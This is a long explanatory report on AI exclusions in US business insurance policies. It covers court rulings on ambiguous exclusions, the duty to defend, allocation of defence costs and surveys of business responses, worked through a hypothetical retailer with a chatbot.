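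Wynndalco, an Illinois technology firm, won with this argument. It had bought access to a facial recognition database from Clearview AI for $47,500 and resold it for $48,450 to a purchasing agent for the Chicago police. People whose faces were in the database brought two class actions under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Wynndalco's policy covered publications that violate privacy, but an exclusion removed coverage for claims of violating any law that limits the collection or distribution of information.

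Judge Rovner (2023), in *Citizens Insurance Company of America v. Wynndalco Enterprises, LLC*, accepted that the exclusion, read literally, ruled out cover for claims under the biometric law. But it would also have ruled out claims under copyright law and other statutes, which made up much of the advertising cover that the policy promised. The federal appeals court found that this conflict made the exclusion ambiguous and ruled that the insurer had to defend Wynndalco. It did so even though a literal reading would have left some cover, such as for defamation claims that don't depend on a statute.

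Within six months, the Illinois Appellate Court disagreed in *National Fire v. Visual Pak*, as Jenner & Block's *The Illinois State Courts Strike Back* recounts. It held that a similar exclusion did bar claims under the biometric law. According to Casemine's *Clarifying Insurer Duty to Defend BIPA Claims*, the court read the exclusion as applying to privacy statutes and found that this didn't eliminate the policy's privacy coverage, because the policy still covered privacy claims that don't rely on a statute.

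Businesses in one state could therefore get different rulings in federal and state courts. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a later case in which the court noted the split and turned instead to a 2021 Illinois Supreme Court ruling. That ruling limited a similar exclusion to laws on methods of communication, such as telephone calls and emails, which preserved cover for a tanning salon accused of sharing customers' biometric data.

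Other courts accept the argument only if the exclusion leaves almost no cover. Crowell & Moring's *New York District Court Confirms Insurance Coverage Must Mean Something* reports one such case, in which an excess policy excluded residential work and all of the policyholder's work was residential. The federal court rewrote the policy to provide some cover. The law firm says courts are particularly unlikely to enforce such an exclusion if the insurer knew what kind of business it was insuring.

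Tansley's policy still covers falling shelves, delivery accidents and injuries from defective chairs, so CG 40 47 has not made it worthless. *Wynndalco* also gives Tansley little support, because the exclusion in that case removed types of claim that the policy expressly promised to cover, while CG 40 47 removes claims linked to one technology. If an employee copies a rival's slogan without using AI, Tansley's advertising cover still applies.

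Policyholder Pulse expects the argument to become stronger as AI spreads. Once businesses use AI in marketing, scheduling and customer service, an insurer could refuse nearly any claim if even a remote link to AI were enough. Tansley could use this to argue against the broadest reading of "arising out of" in the wet floor claim, though not to remove the exclusion. The argument is little help with the chatbot claim, because a court can apply the exclusion to a chatbot's bad advice and leave most of the policy intact.

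In the article reposted by United Policyholders, Lowenstein Sandler applies the argument to its example of a malpractice claim against a firm that had used AI in its marketing. Lowenstein Sandler says the insured firm might still win if enforcing the exclusion would eliminate all of the policy's cover. Arguing for a narrow reading of the exclusion seems safer for that firm, since its marketing had nothing to do with the malpractice and it wouldn't have to prove that the policy had become worthless.

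### Lawsuits that mix covered and excluded claims

A CGL insurer usually has a duty to defend, which is broader than its duty to pay damages. In most states the duty to defend depends mainly on what the complaint alleges. If any allegation might be covered, the insurer must generally defend the whole lawsuit, including the parts its policy excludes.

Tansley has a strong claim to a defence because the shopper's complaint probably won't mention AI. Santiago (2026), in *Bar’s insurer played the assault card*, reported a similar dispute in November. Somebody had sued the Tow Bar Inn, and its insurer, Utica First, tried to rely on an exclusion for assaults. A New York appeals court ordered the insurer to defend the bar because the complaint alleged only negligence.

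Some states let insurers use facts from outside the complaint, and an insurer there that learned of the rota could cite it immediately. Even an insurer that must defend a claim can reserve the right to refuse to pay the judgment later. A lawyer chosen by Tansley's insurer might then learn how the manager wrote the rota, which is what the insurer needs to know to refuse payment. The New York court also required Utica First to pay for independent counsel, and Tansley should ask its insurer to pay for independent counsel too.

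The customer with the broken wrist may sue over both the chatbot's advice and the unstable bookcase. Tansley would argue that the insurer must defend the whole case because the bookcase allegation has nothing to do with AI. But CG 40 47 excludes injuries rather than allegations, and both allegations concern the same injury. Under Georgia's but-for test, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI however her lawyer described it.

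Tansley could argue that its policy still covers an employee's failure to check the chatbot's answers, because CG 40 47 contains no wording about careless supervision of AI. By contrast, the assault exclusion that ISO released alongside its AI forms, which PropertyCasualty360 reproduces, also excludes negligent hiring, training and supervision of the person responsible. This argument should at least help to show that the complaint might be covered, though a court using the but-for test could still reject it.

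An insurer's duty to defend has limits. In Georgia, an insurer must defend a policyholder if the complaint is even arguably within the policy, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, but Home Depot still lost. Another firm, Plunkett Cooney, points out that the banks' own complaints attributed their losses to the data breach.

Meta lost a similar dispute in Delaware in February 2026. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, explain that Meta's insurers did not have to defend thousands of lawsuits accusing the company of designing its platforms to addict children. The complaints described deliberate design choices, which the court did not regard as the kind of accident a CGL policy covers. The ruling did not depend on an AI exclusion. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg calls the decision an "early skirmish" over cover for social media and AI. The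 decision should threaten Tansley less, because its customer complains of careless advice, but a complaint alleging that Tansley knowingly left a dangerous chatbot running could give its insurer the same argument.

An insurer may also try to recover what it spent on the defence. California allows this for claims that the policy never even potentially covered. Illinois generally doesn't, unless the policy gives the insurer that right.

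### Defence costs under a D&O policy

Under many D&O policies, especially those of public companies, the insurer has no duty to defend. The company hires its own lawyers, and the insurer reimburses or advances the costs of defending covered claims. If a lawsuit includes both covered and excluded claims, the company and the insurer have to divide the costs, often under a clause that only requires them to use their best efforts to agree.

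Suppose Tansley's shareholders sue over its statements about AI forecasting and also accuse it of hiding the cost of closing shops. Its D&O policy has Berkley's exclusion, and the defence costs $1 million. If the insurer attributes 70 per cent of the defence work to the AI allegations, it will offer $300,000, less any deductible. If the policy included a duty to defend, the insurer would usually have to pay the whole $1 million.

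Tansley can argue that its lawyers would have had to read the same emails and interview the same executives even without the AI allegations. Work that served both parts of the case would then count as covered. If $600,000 of the work served both parts and another $100,000 concerned only the shop closures, the insurer would owe $700,000. Some courts use similar reasoning for settlements. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a D&O insurer had to cover a whole settlement unless the uncovered claims had made it larger. A more detailed allocation clause might produce a different result.

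### Using an earlier policy

Policyholders can also argue that if an insurer needed to add an AI exclusion in 2026, its 2025 policy must have covered AI. Crawford calls the new exclusions a "strong indicator" that insurers recognise this. Policyholder Pulse reports that courts sometimes accept such a change as evidence that the older policy was broader.

Insurers can reply that the exclusions only clarify what the policy always meant, as PropertyCasualty360's analysis partly does. In Home Depot's dispute with its insurers, one insurer had expressly excluded the kind of losses at issue from later policies, and Home Depot took this as a sign that the earlier policies covered them. The court was not persuaded, because the later wording was not part of the earlier contract. It compared the argument to using the records of a later Congress to work out what an earlier one had meant.

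Tansley may not need the argument. If its old CGL policy covers bodily injury and no exclusion applies, the policy covers the customer's broken wrist. The argument is more useful when an insurer relies on an older exclusion, such as one for professional services, and says that the exclusion always included AI.

An older CGL policy helps only if the injury happened while the policy was in force. If Tansley's policy renewed with CG 40 47 on 1 July 2026, the old policy would cover an injury in June but not one in August, even if the chatbot had been giving the same advice for years.

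The argument could also hurt Tansley if it had a claim under each policy. In a dispute over the June injury, Tansley would argue that the exclusion took away cover it used to have, but in a dispute over a slip in August, it would argue that the exclusion took away very little. The two arguments are compatible, because the exclusion might apply to chatbots but not to wet floors. The insurer would still quote Tansley's argument about the June injury in the August dispute.

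Late notice can defeat a claim under an older policy. In another biometric case, described by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the federal appeals court kept to its position in *Wynndalco*. But whether the company, Mullins, could recover its defence costs under a 2015 policy still depended on whether it had told its insurer about the lawsuit in time. Tansley should keep its old policies and promptly report a claim under every policy that might apply, without waiting to find out which insurer is responsible.

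### What a winnable lawsuit is worth

Tansley has a fairly good case over the wet floor, particularly if the cleaner was simply late. But even a good case is worth much less than policy wording that prevents the dispute. The table below assumes that Tansley has a 60 per cent chance of winning against its insurer and would pay $150,000 in legal fees for the lawsuit. The refused amount includes the shopper's damages and the cost of defending her claim.

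| Amount the insurer refuses | Average recovery before fees | Average result after fees | Payment under clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $60,000 | A loss of $90,000 | $100,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| $500,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 |

On these figures, suing over less than $250,000 is not worthwhile for Tansley, although it would probably win. Most slips cost less than that, so an insurer could refuse to pay for many of them with little risk of a lawsuit. The chatbot claim is harder to win. If Tansley's chance were 20 per cent, suing over a $1 million refusal would gain it only $50,000 on average.

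Some states require an insurer that loses a coverage lawsuit to pay the policyholder's legal fees, which would make smaller claims worth pursuing. Many also award extra damages against an insurer that refuses a claim unreasonably. The lack of rulings on AI exclusions makes those damages harder to win, because an insurer that misreads untested wording can often argue that its mistake was reasonable.

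A dispute with an insurer can last for years, and in the meantime Tansley may have to pay its own lawyers and decide whether to settle with the shopper without knowing who will pay. The insurer faces uncertainty too, so the two sides may agree to split the cost. That could be tolerable for a chain of 40 shops, but a single shop might run out of money before reaching an agreement.

The arguments are therefore more useful as a fallback than as a reason to accept a broad exclusion. A small change in wording can have a large effect. In 2004, the Texas Supreme Court held that "due to" in an exclusion requires a more direct cause than "arising out of". Tansley could avoid a court dispute over whether the exclusion applies to the rota if it can persuade its insurer to confirm in the policy that CG 40 47 doesn't apply to AI-drafted schedules.

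Tansley should also check the policy's terms for resolving disputes. Home Depot's case was in a federal court in Ohio, but the judges applied Georgia law because only Georgia had a significant connection to the contract. A policy may instead name the state whose law applies, or require arbitration, which is usually private and creates no precedent. An Illinois retailer that agreed to Florida law could lose the benefit of *Koloms*.

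## What businesses are known to have done

Lawyers and brokers published a lot of advice about AI exclusions in 2026, but there is little evidence of how many businesses followed it. No insurer, broker or regulator appears to have published a count of the businesses that received an exclusion at renewal, got one removed or bought AI cover instead. Surveys mostly measure how many businesses use AI, worry about it or would like to insure it.

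Six surveys come closest to showing how businesses responded to the exclusions. The Geneva Association asked insurance buyers about cover for generative AI. The broker Gallagher (2026) asked businesses how they used AI, and its *2026 Business Owners Survey* (2026) covered owners' worries and plans. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber, Catastrophe, and AI Top Risk Concerns as Protection Gaps Persist* (2026) describes RiskScan, a survey by Munich Re's US business and an industry association. Rosanes cites ServiceTitan's survey of contractors. FERMA, a federation of European risk managers' associations, ran the sixth survey with the consultancy PwC, and Insurance Insider's *Connect the Dots* analysed the results.

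| Survey | Published | People asked | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Association | October 2025 | 600 insurance decision-makers in six countries | Nothing itself, but it is the insurance industry's research body |
| Gallagher, AI use | February 2026 | More than 1,200 businesses worldwide | Insurance broking |
| Gallagher, business owners | June 2026 | 1,000 US business owners | Insurance broking |
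| RiskScan | June 2026 | More than 800 US insurance buyers and sellers | Insurance, including AI cover |
| ServiceTitan | 2026 | More than 1,000 leaders of contracting firms | Software for contractors |
| FERMA and PwC | October 2026 | More than 1,300 risk and insurance managers, 78% of them European | Consulting, in PwC's case |

Most of these sponsors gain if businesses worry about their insurance. A bigger problem is that neither the Geneva Association's survey nor Gallagher's AI survey can show how businesses responded, because both came out before the law firms' April advice and before most businesses had reached their first renewal under ISO's exclusions.

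### Audits of AI use

Gallagher's AI survey comes closest to a count of audits. It found that 63 per cent of businesses used AI in at least part of their operations. An infographic from Gallagher (2026) reports that only 46 per cent had risk-management processes for it. The wording suggests this means 46 per cent of the businesses using AI, which would be about 29 per cent of all those surveyed. *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag* (2026), an article on the same survey, reports that between 43 and 56 per cent had adopted measures to reduce AI risk, depending on the measure.

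A business can have a risk-management process without listing its AI tools or checking them against its insurance. The process might only forbid staff to paste customers' data into chatbots. The share of businesses that had done the kind of audit Jones Day recommends was therefore probably well below 46 per cent in February. It may have risen since, because some insurers now ask about AI on their application forms.

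Many businesses may see no need for an audit. In the same survey, 93 per cent were confident they understood the risks of AI, about twice the share that had a process for managing them.

Gallagher also found that 38 per cent of the business owners already using AI applied it to risk assessment (Recamara, 2026, *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist*). These owners were using AI to assess their risks, so the figure is not evidence that they audited the risks of using AI.

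### Exclusions and vendor contracts

Insurers' filings cannot show which customers received an exclusion. *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026), an opinion article critical of the exclusions, notes that some insurers that filed exclusions had not put them into effect. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, made the same point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026).

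Kenneally nevertheless believes that many companies have lost cover they assumed they had, "often without notice". If insurers did fail to give notice, some of those exclusions may not yet apply in states such as New York and Florida, where the old terms can continue. Hinton went further, writing in a headline that most companies don't know they have lost cover. Recamara likewise wrote in June that most business owners did not yet know about the ISO exclusions, but neither article cites a survey that asked businesses what they knew.

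It is plausible that most owners haven't heard of the exclusions, but much less clear that most have lost cover. *Policy wordings written for 'pre-AI world'* reported Gallagher's finding that most policies did not explicitly address AI, and Rosanes was still describing insurers' wording that way in September. A business whose policy doesn't mention AI has no exclusion to negotiate, so we can't infer from its inaction whether it would have followed the lawyers' advice.

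In October the broker WTW said that policyholders were asking whether their insurance covered losses from generative AI (Rosanes, 2026, *AI tops AXA's risk ranking*). That is a step towards negotiating, but it doesn't show that any of them obtained better terms. The lack of announced successes is only weak evidence that they failed, because companies rarely publicise their insurance terms, and doing so would tell future claimants how much cover they have.

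There is even less evidence that businesses changed their vendor contracts. Findings from CSIS and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggest that customers mostly sign what vendors offer. But neither body compared contracts from before and after an insurer excluded AI, so a retailer that demanded a higher liability cap because of its July renewal would not show up in their findings.

### Wanting AI cover and buying it

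In the Geneva Association's survey, over 90 per cent of respondents wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Asked which insurance should cover these risks, more than half chose cyber insurance and a little over 40 per cent chose a standalone AI policy, according to Carrier Management. Many respondents may have wanted their existing insurance to keep covering these risks, rather than to buy one of the new AI policies.

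Paying 10 per cent more might also buy very little. For the single shop in the earlier example, that would add $300 to a $3,000 policy, while AI cover costs $4,000. An insurer that accepted $300 would lose money, and the shop would probably refuse to pay $4,000, so both could truthfully tell a survey that they were interested in AI insurance and still not agree on a price.

Neil Kessler, chief executive of the broker CRC Specialty, describes AI cover as harder to sell than the survey implies. In October he thought it might take real losses to sell it, according to *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026). He said businesses recognised their exposure, but he expected a harder conversation about potential losses and insurance budgets. His view deserves some weight because a broker has little to gain from understating demand for something it sells.

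Kenneally told Hinton in November that "most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies". She gave no number, and her company has an interest in persuading underwriters that the market needs better evidence, but she is very likely right. A year earlier, a summary from the Geneva Association described standalone AI products as "nascent", with only a few insurers testing them, and several of the products a retailer might buy did not exist until 2026.

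Companies that sell AI seem keener than other businesses to buy cover for it. Andrea Ward of CRC Insurance Services saw demand from businesses whose core products are based on AI, and her firm helped to develop cover for them, according to Insurance Business' *AI will define insurance's future, but coverage is still catching up*. ElevenLabs, for example, insured its voice agents. Such companies can use their insurance to win business, because corporate customers often ask suppliers for proof of cover, whereas shoppers at a retailer like Tansley Home do not.

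Business owners can worry about a risk without insuring against it, even when the insurance is well established. In Gallagher's survey of business owners, 53 per cent named flooding as a top weather threat but only 30 per cent had flood insurance, which means at least 43 per cent of those who named flooding had no flood cover. The same may be true of cyber insurance. Gallagher found that 44 per cent of owners would like to buy or expand it, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, but some of them may not do so.

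### How many AI losses businesses have had

Kessler's view makes sense if few businesses have suffered an AI loss or know a competitor that has. Saini reported Marsh's John Doyle as saying that AI claims had been "very limited", which fits. Marsh opposes broad exclusions, so it has a reason to emphasise this, but as a very large broker it is also well placed to know.

Doyle's remark and Gallagher's AI survey could both be accurate, although one in five of the insurance professionals surveyed said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Each of them may deal with many clients. If 100 brokers took part, each with 200 clients, and 20 of them knew of one loss each, that would be 20 losses among 20,000 businesses, or one in a thousand.

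The same professionals reported that insurance had fully covered just over half of these losses. The rest should not be attributed to AI exclusions, because the survey, which Gallagher published in February, asked about the previous year, when most policies had no such exclusion. Even without an exclusion, deductibles, low limits or the lack of a suitable policy could each leave a loss partly uninsured.

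### The FERMA survey

*Risk managers' insurability fears drop sharply, FERMA survey finds* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the share of risk managers who feared some risks would become uninsurable fell from 53 per cent in 2024 to 37 per cent in 2026, even though high premiums and exclusions persisted. This decline seems at first to conflict with the idea of a crisis over AI exclusions.

The survey doesn't measure AI exclusions in the United States, though. Only about 290 of its respondents worked outside Europe, and only some of those worked in the United States. The fear was also mostly about risks other than AI. In 2024 risk managers thought climate-related damage and natural disasters were the most likely to become uninsurable (73 per cent), followed by cyber attacks (55 per cent) and supply chain disruption (34 per cent), according to Captive International's *FERMA survey reveals rising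 concerns over uninsurable risks*. Property insurance has become cheaper since then, which could explain much of the fall, whatever insurers did about AI.

Insurance Insider reports that 27 per cent of respondents to the FERMA survey had used a captive or something similar in the past year, down from 37 per cent in 2024. The share retaining more risk also fell, from 73 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 56 per cent in 2026. Cheaper commercial insurance probably explains both changes.

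These figures show no rush to self-insure, but they could easily miss a move to put AI risks into captives. A company that added AI risks to a captive it already owned would count as a captive user both before and after. Captive use in the US may also differ from that in Europe. Insurance Insider notes that its US sister publication had reported rapid growth in captives there and expected it to continue. The sister publication attributed the growth to expensive property insurance in earlier years and difficulties with general liability, not to AI.

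### Large and small contractors

AI ranked among the top three business risks for large, mid-sized and smaller firms in Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026). Firms differ in whether they have time to do something about it, and the building trade is a good example.

Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace that counted the exclusions, notes that large construction companies employ risk managers who watch insurers' filings, while smaller contractors leave this to their brokers. If a broker had 300 small contractors as clients, spending 20 minutes checking each renewal for AI terms would take 100 hours, not counting the time needed to ask clients how they use AI or to negotiate with insurers. A large builder's risk manager has only one company's policies to read, and the builder pays enough in premiums to get an answer from its insurers.

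Small contractors may not be using AI less. In ServiceTitan's survey, 38 per cent of contractors reported that AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17 per cent in 2025. The most common uses were estimating costs (24 per cent) and managing bids (22 per cent). ServiceTitan sells software to contractors and benefits from enthusiasm about technology.

Trades Coverage warns that using AI for one estimate could bring a later claim within an exclusion. For most estimates, the risk is smaller than this suggests. If an AI tool underestimates the cost of rewiring an office, the contractor or its customer loses money, which a CGL policy wouldn't normally cover anyway. AI design decisions are more serious. If a tool specifies too thin a beam and a ceiling falls on someone, the contractor needs the bodily injury cover that CG 40 47 removes. A small contractor could do a lot to protect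 itself by having a qualified person check AI designs, even if its policy never changes.

No published survey appears to compare how large and small firms responded to AI exclusions. FERMA's respondents work for organisations big enough to need a risk manager, while Gallagher's business owners probably run smaller ones. But the two surveys also covered different countries and asked different questions, so comparing their answers would not isolate the effect of size. Large companies probably followed more of the April advice, since much of it assumes a legal department and an influential broker, but this is only an inference from their resources.

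### Whether exclusions slow the adoption of AI

CSIS makes the strongest claim about how businesses will react. It argues that AI adoption in the United States "will undoubtedly slow" if insurers exclude AI at the next renewals, because many companies will not do what they cannot insure. In its worst case, the AI revolution comes to a "screeching halt".

CSIS's leading example is the insurance sanctions that cut Iran's oil exports in 2012. Tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their liability insurance, and nearly all major oil ports refuse to let an uninsured tanker dock. The comparison is not very close, because nobody checks a shop's CGL policy before an employee opens a chatbot. Business customers often demand proof of insurance from suppliers, as CSIS points out. But the usual certificate may not mention an AI exclusion, so a contractor could keep using AI tools without losing the customer.

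An exclusion can therefore slow adoption mainly by worrying the business itself, which must first know about it. CSIS's forecast is hard to reconcile with Kenneally's complaint, because if most companies don't know they have lost cover, the loss cannot yet be changing their decisions. That could change quickly after a well-publicised case in which an insurer refused to pay for an AI accident and the business failed.

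Data from 2026 show no general slowdown in AI adoption. The share of businesses using AI in Gallagher's survey rose from 45 to 63 per cent in a year, although this growth came before most businesses could have encountered an exclusion. In June, 47 per cent of the US business owners Gallagher surveyed planned to increase their spending on AI during the year. In late November, Marsh still described adoption as rising, according to *Marsh flags AI productivity gap as 2027's defining business risk* (Rosanes, 2026). Marsh's main concern was that the benefits were hard to measure, which may be a more common reason to hesitate than insurance. Phillips cites a McKinsey finding that 88 per cent of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business.

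CSIS could argue that adoption would have risen faster without the exclusions, and these figures cannot rule that out. The figures also count any use of AI, so if Tansley shut down its chatbot because of CG 40 47 but kept its forecasting system, it would still be among McKinsey's 88 per cent. The first uses that exclusions discourage are likely to be those that can injure people, such as safety advice and structural design. Some of that might be good, since it is not obvious that a business should run a chatbot if it cannot afford to pay for the chatbot's mistakes.

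A better test would compare similar businesses with and without an exclusion. Suppose an insurer adds CG 40 47 to every contractor's policy when it renews in 2026. By July, contractors that renewed in January have had the exclusion for six months, while those that renew in December don't have it yet. A contractor's renewal month usually has little to do with its attitude to AI, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The results below are invented.

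| Contractors | Using AI for design in January | In July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed in January, with the exclusion | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Renewing in December | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

If AI use rose in both groups, but six points less among contractors with the exclusion, that would be good evidence for CSIS's forecast. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 contractors in each group, but it easily could with 100. If there were no gap, it would help to ask the January group whether they knew about the exclusion, because the result would count heavily against the forecast only if they did.

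The comparison would fail if the insurer added the exclusion only for customers whose use of AI worried it. Those customers would already use more AI than the others, so the exclusion might appear to encourage AI use. An insurer that treats all its contractors alike could make the comparison from its own records, as long as it asks about AI more than once a year.
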